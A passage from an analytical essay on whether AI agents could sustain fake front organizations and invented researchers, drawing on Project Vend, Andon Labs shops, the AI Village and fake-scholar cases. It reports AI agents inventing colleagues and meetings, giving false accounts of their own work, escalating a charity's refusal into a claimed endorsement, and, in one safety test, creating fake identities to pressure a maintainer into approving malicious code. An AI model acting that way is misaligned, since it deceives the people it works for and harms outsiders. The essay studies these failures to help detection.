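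HurumoAI produced a working app without Ratliff writing any code, and thousands of people have used it. The company had raised no money by the spring of 2026, although Kyle had been pitching to investors.

All five agents set up LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn, which doesn't allow bots, quickly banned four of them, but Kyle's lasted long enough to collect more than 300 connections. Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of these people knew that Kyle was an AI. LinkedIn's marketing department, which had heard the podcast, then invited Ratliff and Kyle to speak to its staff by video. More than 500 employees attended, and LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day.

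LinkedIn's ordinary checks caught most of the agents, but LinkedIn banned Kyle only after his maker had presented him to the company. It has removed other openly artificial accounts, including at least two "co-workers" advertised as open to work, according to 404 Media. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had also blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments. That figure covers only comments, so it is of little use for estimating how many fake employees go unnoticed.

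### A shop in an office

In Project Vend, a narrower test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, and the employees also played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

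The shop lost money, partly because Claudius didn't do what it said it would. It announced that it would stop giving out discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

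Anthropic's employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to the company's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that somebody had modified it as an April Fools' joke to believe it was human. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode.

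A front would want its personas to claim to be human, but it couldn't risk one making appointments nobody can keep. The false note may be more worrying than the blazer, because an agent that relies on its notes has no other record of what happened last week.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that lasted several months and used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Claudius got a customer database, a better web browser and two AI colleagues: a chief executive called Seymour Cash and an agent that made merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

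Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. When somebody asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that a newer model, new instructions and new tools arrived together, so it is hard to say how much the procedure helped.

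Seymour, the AI chief executive, was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Some nights Seymour and Claudius, the agent it oversaw, exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Both ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so Seymour was a poor check on Claudius. The merchandise agent, which had a clearly separate job, did better.

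Outsiders could also lead Claudius to false conclusions about its own company. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an Anthropic employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organization had voted for one option. Claudius accepted the claim, got confused about what the vote was for, and announced that another employee, Mihir, was now the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to put Seymour back in charge.

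Someone who doubts a firm could therefore ask about a colleague who doesn't exist. A real employee will probably ask who that is, while an agent like Claudius might answer as if the colleague were real. Nobody seems to have tested this on a deceptive agent, and newer models may be harder to fool.

The agents needed a lot of human help even in the second phase. People delivered the goods, approved purchases and got the agents out of bad deals with customers. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked the system into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5 when Anthropic let them try it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

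### An AI manager with human employees

In 2026, Andon Labs gave a real shop to Luna, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and told Luna to open a store for less than $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist (2026). Luna had a company credit card, a phone number, email and access to the security cameras, as Ryan writes in RetailWire. It chose what to sell and hired two full-time employees.

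Luna got the store ready for opening day but didn't schedule anyone to work there. This is a small mistake for a shop, but a front organization that missed its first appointment might not get a second one. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI wrote that summary, so it isn't strong evidence by itself, though the false statements would fit what Ratliff saw.

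Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff thought the eggs would explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

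At both businesses, a lead agent makes the main decisions and other agents handle purchasing, customers and logistics, Fortune (2026) reports. The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help. An invented employer would have to manage a similar series of contacts with strangers.

But Andon Labs provided much of what made the shop believable. It signed the lease, and Fortune says it formally employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their pay. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it makes most decisions alone but takes strategic doubts and broken tools, such as a checkout tool it couldn't repair, to "the Board". The post is an AI's description of its own independence, so it deserves some caution, but the admission that it needs help is believable.

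### Emails from the AI Village

In the AI Village, a nonprofit called Sage gives agents from several companies their own computers, lasting memories and a group chat. The project began in April 2025 with four agents. They work for a few hours a day toward goals that can take weeks. Early on, they raised $2,000 for charity and organized an event in San Francisco that 23 people attended, according to Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. So a group of agents can get strangers to attend an event in person, at least when the project is public and people find it interesting.

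The agents did much worse when they wrote to outside organizations. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The models invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the emails contained false statements.

One of these falsehoods grew as it passed between agents. The agents had built a tool that checks who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, sent separate refusals to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which counted as "social proof". Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1, which had understood the refusal it received, eventually claimed that Heifer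 was deploying the tool worldwide.

Opus 4.1's notes contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof. The software included these notes with every prompt, but the agent didn't notice the contradiction, so a better memory wouldn't have fixed this. The AI Village team found no message in which an agent stated that it meant to lie.

Most agents also began with accurate emails to games journalists, then started inventing claims after about five to ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had seemed the most truthful agent in the project, made up testimonials from teachers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all of them accurate. GPT-5 also sent seven and included some made-up endorsements.

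When OpenAI's o3 lacked a detail, it filled in a plausible placeholder and later tended to treat it as real, another habit that would matter to a front. It invented a man called Alex Doe for a personal website, and it insisted that it had a phone and could call venues for the team. The AI Village team suspects that when the software shortens an agent's memory to save space, it first drops the note that something was made up.

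The project's own log has a similar error. An AI-written summary on the site of AI Digest, which runs the Village, says the emails to charities got no responses, but Heifer had replied twice.

The team has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. The agents identified themselves in some of their messages. Willison describes how Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, was angry to receive a thank-you note credited to "Claude Opus 4.5 AI Village". In a fundraising post on the project's first anniversary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced itself as an AI in the first sentence.

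### More personas, more contradictions

The Heifer story involved a handful of agents that were all trying to promote the same tool. With a larger staff, the pairs that have to agree multiply just as they do on a group video call. Each of n personas can contradict any of the n − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Three personas make 3 pairs, and twelve make 66. Four times as many personas therefore means 22 times as many pairs.

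A shared record makes this easier. If every persona works from one document that lists who founded the firm, who works on what and what each client has been told, each persona has to be consistent only with that document rather than with every colleague. This cuts the number of comparisons from 66 to 12. The table assumes, for illustration, that each comparison has an independent 2% chance of turning up a contradiction.

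| Personas | Pairs | Chance of at least one contradiction | Comparisons with a shared record | Chance of at least one contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | 3 | 6% |
| 6 | 15 | 26% | 6 | 11% |
| 12 | 66 | 74% | 12 | 22% |

This mainly benefits large fronts. AI agents have an advantage here over human staff because they can check the record before every message, while a person has to remember it or look it up.

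The experiments also show where a shared record fails. It covers only what somebody has written down, and a model may invent an answer to an unexpected question, as Kyle did. If a client asks a colleague the same question before that answer is recorded, the colleague may give a different one. The record also grows. An agent can't read 300 pages closely before each reply, and shortening them loses details. Mistakes can spread through the record too. If one agent misreads a refusal as an endorsement and records it, the others will soon repeat it.

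Such a mistake doesn't make the front's employees contradict each other, so a client would have to ask Heifer to discover it. False claims about real organizations are therefore riskier for a front than false claims about its own staff, and the agents in the Village made a great many of the riskier kind.

Contradictions matter only if somebody compares the accounts. Most targets deal with one or two personas and see very few of the 66 pairs. An investigator can compare all 66, which is roughly how the Focus Lens journalists who also listed VAG as an employer were exposed.

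### What open experiments leave untested

Most of the people in these experiments knew they were dealing with AI, or could easily have found out, which probably made them more forgiving. Ratliff's intern had chosen to work with AI agents, so a forgotten assignment was to be expected. An official who had never met his new client might take the same lapse as a warning sign. He might also excuse it, as participants did in the week-long WhatsApp experiment when the agent introduced itself twice.

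Openness also made the agents' work harder in some ways. Anthropic's employees spent months trying to trick Claudius for fun, which few targets of a front would do. The experiments are therefore decent evidence of the mistakes agents make but poor evidence of whether an unsuspecting person would notice them.

The Wire by Acutus, a news site that used AI without saying so, came closer to a real front. It generated articles and emailed people for interviews in the name of a reporter called Michael Chen. Tom's Hardware reports that one recipient looked for Chen and found no record that he worked there. The email came from a generic address, and a detection tool flagged its text as AI-generated.

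Nobody seems to have read much of what the site published. Its database showed that 42 of its 94 stories still carried a "needs revision" label from the site's own AI reviewer when published. The investigation traced a connection to OpenAI's political operation. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) calls the site a clumsy experiment that failed for obvious reasons. That seems fair, so the case is weak evidence of what a careful operator could do.

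Agents have also invented people without permission. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute hadn't expected anything this severe, according to Scientific American.

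This is better evidence of what an agent might try than of what it could sustain. The identities only had to support one request in one test, and the maintainer could judge the code without knowing who sent it. A person who gets a consulting offer usually has nothing comparable to inspect.

The models in Project Vend and HurumoAI date from 2025, and newer ones do better at long tasks. IntuitionLabs reports that some models now build up substantial wealth over a simulated year on Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business. But the test rewards making money, and an agent could do well on it while telling two suppliers different things, because simulated suppliers don't talk to each other unless programmed to. Anthropic also warns that simulations can't reproduce the variety of odd situations its real shop ran into.

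Agents with a human supervisor can probably handle the routine work of a small front for months, because the supervisor can correct the record and step in when a conversation goes wrong. Without a supervisor, an agent could plausibly keep up one persona with a few contacts for some weeks. No public experiment has shown unsupervised agents running a dozen personas for that long among people who don't know they are dealing with AI and have a reason to check.

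## The missing track record

Even a front whose AI agents never contradicted each other would have trouble explaining what it was doing five years ago. A real organization leaves a track record as it works, including filings, contracts and former employees. The most useful parts are independent records, which somebody else holds and the organization can't edit. A language model can write five years of newsletters, but it can't backdate them in a web archive.

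Of the five companies that FDD found on one server, only Smiao Intelligence seemed real. It had registered its web domain in 2017. A company with the same name as its apparent parent had existed in China since 2012, and a Chinese government website listed the parent as a recognized trademark agency. The oldest domain among the other four companies dated from March 2024. A commercial database of Asian companies had no entry for Wavemax in Singapore or for Tsubasa Insight, the supposed policy consultancy, in Japan. The Japan Times (2025) noted that little public information existed about any of the four.

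Smiao's history didn't make it honest, though, since FDD thinks people connected with it built the other four. A track record is good evidence that an organization exists and has done something, but it doesn't show whom the organization serves today.

### Who holds the records

The last column of this table gives rough judgments, not measurements.

| Trace | Who holds it | Can a front backdate it? | Honest firms under two years old that lack it |
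| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old domain and hosting history | Domain registries and companies that log internet data | No, but a domain may have had an earlier owner | Nearly all |
| Old copies of the website | Web archives | No | Nearly all |
| Several years of filed accounts | Company registers | No | All |
| License | Regulators and professional bodies | No | Most, because most trades don't need one |
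| Contracts | Clients and public purchasing databases | Only if a client helps | Most lack a public one |
| Court and tax records | Courts and tax authorities | No | Most lack court records; tax records are usually confidential |
| Press coverage | Publishers | Not at an established outlet, but easily on a site the front runs | Most |
| Former staff | The people themselves | Only if real people lie for it | Many |
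| Clients who confirm the work | The clients | Only if real people lie for it | Some |

Outsiders can't see some of these records. In Britain, anyone can look up a small company's accounts, but most American states don't make private firms publish any. A genuine American consultancy with ten years of clients may therefore have hardly more public filings than RiverMerge did.

Hosting history is useful because a front can change its website but not the logs that others have kept. RiverMerge stopped using a niche Chinese email provider in June 2024, and by late March 2025 it had removed its Colorado address from its website. FDD could still find the old provider in historical internet records and the address in the state's company register.

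Unlike a filing, former staff and clients can answer questions, but this helps only if the person checking finds them without the firm's help. Nisos, a company that investigates online threats, studied a North Korean group whose members took remote jobs under false identities. The group had set up a website for a fictitious company, apparently to confirm its members' invented work histories. Nisos didn't see the group use the site, but an employer who contacted the company for a reference would have reached the applicant's own group.

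### Five items from one author

Multiplying the ratios of items that share an author overstates the evidence, and an example with five items shows by how much. Suppose a good website, staff biographies, a well-written letter, client testimonials and a busy news page each favor "real" over "fake" by 3 to 1, which is a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If the five items were independent, their combined weight would be

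3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁵ = 243

or 243 to 1 in the firm's favor. An official who had put the chance of a fake at 20% would now put it at about 0.1%.

Multiplying like this is only right if a fake firm that has one of the items is no more likely than other fakes to have the next, and the same goes for real firms. When one person makes all five items with the same model, a fake that has one will probably have the rest. The official should therefore compare only firms that already have a good website when he weighs the biographies. If 95% of those real firms and 86% of those fakes have good biographies, the biographies favor "real" by only about 1.1 to 1. If each later item adds just as little, the total is

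3 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.4

| What the official has seen | Combined weight in favor of "real" | Probability of a fake, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five independent items | 243 to 1 | about 0.1% |
| Five items by one author, each later one adding 1.1 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | about 5% |
| Five items by one author, the later ones adding nothing | 3 to 1 | about 8% |
| The website and a ten-year filing history | 90 to 1 | about 0.3% |

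The last row reuses the earlier illustrative figures for a filing history, which favor "real" by 30 to 1. That one independent record is far stronger evidence than four extra items from the firm itself.

With AI, the mistake of multiplying is more tempting. When every page took an hour to write, few fake businesses had a hundred pages, so a large site was modest evidence that a business was real. Now the hundredth page takes almost no effort. The byline of "Dr. Manuel Godsin", the supposed academic with the photograph of a law student, appeared on 53 articles online, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the library of the university said to have awarded his doctorate.

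### How fronts have borrowed a past

People who run fronts can't create old records, so some have taken over accounts or pages that already had them. The X account of Focus Lens News, one of the VAGue Focus fronts, was created under another name in November 2014, posted for three days and then went silent until mid-2024. Because of this pattern, OpenAI thought the operators had probably taken it over. In a later case, the Facebook page of a supposed watchdog called "Kenya Watchtower" had started out as "Farmtown5". Facebook displays name changes, so anyone who opened the page's history could see that it had probably begun as a page related to a farming game.

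An old account gives a front an early creation date and perhaps some followers, but not ten years of relevant activity. It also comes with a record of its earlier use, which can look worse than no history.

Other fronts have copied a real firm's past. North Korea uses front companies to win remote technology work and hide where the money goes. *DPRK IT Workers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, examines four whose web domains the US government seized in October 2024. All four sites copied the design or content of real technology firms. One of them, HopanaTech, also displayed customer reviews taken from real companies' websites. It still showed the name of iTechArt, a firm it had copied, in places where removing the name would have taken more than a simple text edit.

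The investigators then used older records to find more of the network. An archived page from early 2024 showed an address in Shenyang for one of the fronts. The office listed next to it belonged to another company, whose website copied an Indian software firm's. Chinese corporate records also listed a company that had once used a Chinese version of the name Hopana and paid employee insurance for only one person. SentinelLABS found these links persuasive, though a shared building or a similar name alone would be weak evidence. Recorded Future's *Inside the Scam* (2025) counts at least seven suspected North Korean fronts in China that imitated technology firms from five countries.

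The consultancies that target American officials copy on a smaller scale. Wavemax described itself as "widely respected for operating independent of political and commercial pressures", a phrase from the website of RAND, a large American think tank. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes a network of more than 100 websites. One of them, Jamestown Advisors, posted the same news item twice, apparently using text from the newspaper The Hill. A model could reword these passages and HopanaTech's reviews, but no customer would confirm having written the reworded reviews.

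The most successful attempt to give front organizations a real track record came before generative AI. Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues (2020), of the research group EU DisinfoLab, describe a 15-year operation to discredit Pakistan at the United Nations and the European Union, and attribute it to an Indian business group. They found that the business group controlled at least ten UN-accredited organizations, all of which had been genuine but defunct before they were revived. One was originally an international committee of the canning industry, but after its revival it mostly sent students to the UN to talk about Pakistan.

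Another revived organization, the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, had been inactive since the late 1970s. Its former chairman, the lawyer Louis Sohn, died in 2006 but apparently attended a meeting of the UN Human Rights Council in 2007 and an event in Washington in 2011. The investigators relied heavily on domain registration history, which they warn would be harder today because people who run such operations now register domains anonymously.

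A former member of the European Parliament and two organizations disputed parts of the report. EU DisinfoLab corrected a few details and stood by its findings.

A revived organization has real accreditation, which an invented front lacks, so it would pass a check against the UN's list. It also avoids a risk of ordinary impersonation, because the original has no staff left to warn anyone. A checker could detect the revival from the break in the organization's history, but would have to ask why a canning committee had become interested in Pakistan, and diplomats apparently had little reason to ask.

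The same operation also produced its own press coverage. Machado and colleagues counted more than 750 fake news outlets in 119 countries. ANI, an Indian news agency, repackaged opinion pieces from one fake outlet as if they came from independent media, and hundreds of fake local news sites helped spread such material. A reader who found a claim on ten of these sites might have thought separate publishers had each checked it.

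A smaller operation used AI for much the same purpose. In 2025, it used ChatGPT to edit an article defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina, then posted comments citing the article as a refutation of Rolling Stone's reporting. OpenAI could connect the comments to the article because the operation had worked on both in ChatGPT. But anyone could have noticed that the six Facebook pages the operation presented as Argentine news outlets had all appeared on October 14 or 15, 2025.

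### New firms and patient operators

Genuine start-ups have no track record either, so a missing one doesn't prove that a firm is a front. How suspicious it is depends on what the firm claims. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of being a front before anyone checks its filings. If 40% of real firms and 98% of fakes lack a ten-year filing history, finding none raises that chance to about 38%. But if the firm says it opened last year, it wouldn't have old filings anyway, so the chance stays at 20%. If it claims ten years of work in a country where nearly every company files accounts, and 5% of real firms making that claim lack the filings compared with 98% of fakes, the chance rises to about 83%.

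People who invent a firm might therefore do better to admit that it is new. They lose the reputation of an old firm, and a careful client will ask about the founders instead. The founders of a real start-up usually have former employers and classmates who remember them, while an invented founder has none. Asking about the founders doesn't help against someone like Yeo, who was a real doctoral student hiding only his employer.

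A bigger limitation is that many targets never look for a record. The FDD analyst Max Lesser says in Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025) that these networks need only "the thinnest veil of cover" for a first approach. Most of the email addresses on one network's pages didn't work. The article also mentions a State Department official sentenced to 48 months in prison for passing defense documents to Chinese intelligence. Court filings say he had dealt with two people who claimed to work for international consulting firms.

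A missing track record matters most when a bank, journalist or security office checks the organization. A job site could also check an employer once for everyone who sees the employer's advertisements. FDD wants LinkedIn to ask people who create company pages for basic proof that the company is legitimate, at least if the company recruits people with security clearances. LinkedIn would have to ask for more than proof of registration, because RiverMerge was registered.

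Operators can also wait for a domain to age, which costs almost nothing. One site in the older FDD network was still recruiting after more than three years, and HopanaTech's domain was almost four years old when the government seized it. But waiting doesn't produce clients, tax payments or former employees, so an old domain deserves little trust without other evidence of a real business.

AI can't shorten the wait, but it may make it cheaper, because one person with a model could keep adding new articles to dozens of sites for years, which used to require staff. Archived copies would show steady activity with real dates, and an investigator who checked only the sites' history would find nothing wrong. To get the other records, the operators would have to run an actual business, as the CIA did with some of its companies. SentinelLABS hypothesizes that a network of real restaurants may have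 provided cover for the company linked to HopanaTech. A front like that has a real track record, to which AI contributes little.

### When chatbots supply the history

Many people now check an unfamiliar name by asking a chatbot or reading the AI summary above the search results. Both can repeat what a front has written about itself. For the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), a reporter published a page on his own website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a fictional championship. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim.

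The trick probably worked because nobody else had written about the subject. Nearly everything online about an invented firm likewise comes from the people who invented it.

A test with a made-up company points the same way, although its design has drawn criticism. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes how an employee of Ahrefs, which sells marketing software, built a website for a fictitious brand, Xarumei, in about an hour. AI produced everything on the site. He then asked eight AI products 56 questions about the brand and tested how they handled conflicting stories from other sites. According to PPC Land, he concluded that "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false."

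Search Engine Journal objected that Xarumei had no outside record, so its own website deserved no more trust than the three sites that contradicted it. This is a fair criticism of a test meant to show how AI treats real brands, but it makes the test more relevant to front organizations, which also lack an outside record. Search Engine Journal also pointed out that Claude got a perfect score for doubting the brand because it refused to visit the website or couldn't. Claude would doubt a real new firm just as much for the same reason.

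The broader worry is that AI-written pages will crowd out everything else. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions with ten web pages each and added 20 AI-written pages per question, one at a time. Once all 20 were added, AI-written pages made up two-thirds of the pages and about 80% of the top ten results. The final answers stayed about as accurate as before, because the model had assembled the new pages from the original ones. But a reader of the top ten results would mostly have seen rewritten versions of the same few sources.

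In a second version of the experiment, the added pages contained deliberate errors. They still made up 19% of the top results under an ordinary keyword-based ranking method, but almost none under an AI ranker. This may not hold for invented firms, since the experiment had real pages competing with the false ones.

On the real web, AI-written pages are a minority of what chatbots cite. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Those sources weren't necessarily false, and none of the questions were about unknown companies, for which the share could be much higher.

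Chatbots may also miss the article that exposes a front. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that AI search tools are less likely than ordinary search to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention earlier research that found reputable news sites more likely than sites with misinformation to block such crawlers. A front would presumably allow all crawlers on its website.

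Chatbots sometimes invent the independent record. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) reports 946 sources that AI models made up when researchers asked them about brands. About two-thirds of the false addresses were on websites that responded, and half of all the addresses led to a missing page on a working site. The models also made up 73 addresses for regulatory information, and the researchers found none of them in a live web search. A reader who didn't open such a link could think that a regulator had a file on the firm.

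A chatbot declining to answer questions about an organization isn't strong evidence that the organization is fake, either. In May and June 2026, Seer Interactive, a real marketing agency, asked six AI tools about itself, and they declined to answer almost a third of the prompts, according to its *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*.

People can avoid most of these problems by looking in the register or archive themselves.

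## Invented researchers and their publications

A researcher's past is largely a list of papers that anyone can open, whereas most of a consultancy's work is private. AI can write such papers, so it can produce much of what people accept as a researcher's track record. It can't backdate them, but this matters less than it would for a supposedly old firm, since many real researchers published their first paper only a year or two ago.

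### Rachel So

In March 2025, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal began publishing papers under the name of Rachel So, a scholar who doesn't exist. They explain in *Project Rachel* (2025) that language models wrote the papers, which were about ten pages each and mostly dealt with AI in academic publishing. They give the total as both "10+" and 13, but list 16 titles for March to November.

Each paper stated that Rachel So was an "AI scientist". Journals and preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, generally don't accept AI authors, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, found them there. Her Google Scholar profile gave a casual reader no sign that she was an AI.

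On August 16, five months after her first paper, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to be a peer reviewer. The researchers who invented her declined and decided not to tell the editor that she wasn't a real person. Her first known citation came ten days later, in a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university. By November she had a handful of citations.

The invitation matters most for a front, because reviewers read unpublished work. But it was a single invitation, and editors short of reviewers often write to strangers whose papers fit the topic. The researchers declined it, so nobody knows whether the journal would have checked who Rachel So was before sending her a manuscript. She may also have gained some credibility because the permanent identifiers of her papers contain "kth", the abbreviation of Monperrus's university.

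No check exposed Rachel So, although a statement in her papers disclosed that she was invented. A deceiver would leave out that statement and could then submit to the journals that were closed to her.

### A fictional scholar with 380 citations

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented an author at a nonexistent university without disclosing that the author was fake. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news and tried to register the author with four preprint servers. Registration failed at arXiv, which required an email address from a credible research institution or an endorsement from another scientist. The other three servers accepted the papers within two days, but one deleted them all two weeks later.

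Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations, all from the author's own papers, and ranked the author 36th among the most cited scholars of fake news. Twenty papers produce exactly this number if each cites the other 19:

20 × 19 = 380

The actual mix was messier because Google Scholar also counted references to papers that nobody had written and kept counting citations from the deleted papers.

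The researchers then posed as the author and paid a company $300 for 50 more citations. The citations appeared within 40 days in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. Two of the papers did not cite any of their listed references in the text.

False papers could inflate Google Scholar citation counts before ChatGPT existed, as Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) showed in *The Google Scholar Experiment*. AI makes such papers easier to produce, and the method still worked in 2025. Smarsly (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics*, describes two papers that a colleague drafted with ChatGPT, revised and posted online without outside peer review. Smarsly's citation count rose by 146 in the two weeks when Google Scholar added the papers, and 125 of the new citations came from them. The test involved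 one real author, so it shows only that such inflation can still happen.

These citation counts could influence even faculty who evaluate other scientists. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed faculty at ten leading universities and found that most of those who do such evaluations consider citation counts. Over 60% of those who consider them get them mainly from Google Scholar. But only 574 of more than 30,000 people answered the survey, and they may not be typical.

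Checking a second database can reveal the inflation. Ibrahim and colleagues picked five real authors with suspicious citation patterns and looked them up in Scopus, which covers only journals that a board has reviewed. On average, 96% of the citations from each author's best year were missing there, compared with 43% for similar authors without such patterns. All 380 of the fictional author's citations would probably have been missing too.

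The researchers also propose a score for citations that arrive in bulk, defined as the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the author at least *n* times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations, 99% score 12 or less. The fictional author would score 19 if each of the author's 20 papers cited the other 19. The bought citations came from only five papers, so they alone would score at most 5. The score is therefore better for detecting crude inflation than small purchases of citations.

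### The freelance journalist Margaux Blanchard

From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance journalist who apparently doesn't exist. In *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) reports that most of the articles named people whom the trade publication Press Gazette couldn't trace. Business Insider published two personal essays in April. Wired followed in May with a feature about couples who marry inside online games, and other outlets then covered the feature. A magazine article looks like better evidence than a preprint because an editor decided to publish it.

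Wired became suspicious only after publication, when Blanchard couldn't give the details its payment system needed. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that an editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as likely human-written. Wired withdrew the article two weeks after publication, once staff had looked more closely at its details, and later admitted that nobody had properly checked the facts. In its May note to readers, Wired said only that the article didn't meet its standards, so other editors had no warning about the author.

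The essays in Business Insider stayed up until August. That month, Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado. Furedi couldn't find the town, which doesn't exist, and asked how she had heard of it. She gave a fluent answer that mentioned public records requests, but when he asked to see them, she ignored the question. Furedi alerted Press Gazette, and Business Insider removed the essays two and a half hours after Press Gazette contacted it.

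Another editor caught Blanchard by accident. The editor made up a source to show what a good pitch needed, and Blanchard replied that she would interview that person. A third editor asked for earlier work and received two scholarly articles with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors' names. He noticed a different surname at the top of the pages and searched for the titles. He said he might have believed her if he had already seen her name in well-known publications. Blanchard later sent editors links to her published articles, so each article she published made the next editor easier to persuade.

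Nobody has publicly identified the person behind Blanchard, and it isn't certain that AI wrote everything. Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'* summarizes a Washington Post investigation, which reported that Business Insider had removed 38 more essays under other names without establishing whether AI was involved. One of these writers described having two teenage daughters and a toddler son in December 2024, but two sons aged eight and nine three months later. Apparently no editor had compared the two essays, though both were on the same website. Roush (2025), in *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays*, quotes The Daily Beast's finding that some of the authors' photos came from elsewhere online.

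### Experts nobody can trace

People can also get into the press as experts without writing an article. Press Gazette identified more than 50 supposed experts it couldn't verify, whom British news outlets had cited over 1,000 times, according to Communicate magazine's *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs*. Their comments often promoted a company's website. A reporter in a hurry gets a usable quotation by email and may never speak to the person.

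For *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026), Press Gazette examined 250 articles that quoted experts, taken from five British news brands. NeoMam, a marketing agency that worked with Press Gazette, searched for each expert on their company's website, in trade publications and on social media. It reports that it could not trace a third of the experts in tabloid articles based on publicity material. This figure can't be generalized to the whole press, because Press Gazette chose titles that had published suspected fakes before. Some of the experts it couldn't trace may be real.

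### Which credentials are hard to invent

Researchers can get some academic credentials on their own, but others require someone else to act. That action is good evidence that the researcher exists only if the person taking it would know. The judgments in the last column of this table are rough.

| Credential | Who has to act | Would they know whether the researcher exists? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper on a website, online profile or self-registered identifier | The researcher | Nobody else is involved |
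| Preprint | On some servers, a moderator or endorser | A moderator rarely; an endorser perhaps |
| Citations | Other authors, unless the researcher writes or buys the citing papers | No |
| Invitation to review | An editor | Not necessarily |
| Institutional email address | A university or employer | Usually |
| Degree | A university | Yes |
| Grant | A funder | Usually |
| Co-author | Another researcher | Usually, unless they have only exchanged messages |
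| Conference talk | Organizers and audience | Yes, if the speaker came in person |

An editor invited Rachel So, and several editors paid for or published Blanchard's work, but they were judging text. When a university employs someone, its staff have usually met the person and seen identity papers.

Even the stronger credentials are weak evidence if a researcher only lists them, as the International Burke Institute did for its experts. An email from a university address is harder to fake than a line on a profile, though someone could have stolen the account. In the Post's investigation, a reporter had been corresponding with a supposed author through a Gmail account. The real academic of that name then wrote from a university address to say that the Gmail account belonged to someone else.

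### What preprint servers and journals changed in 2026

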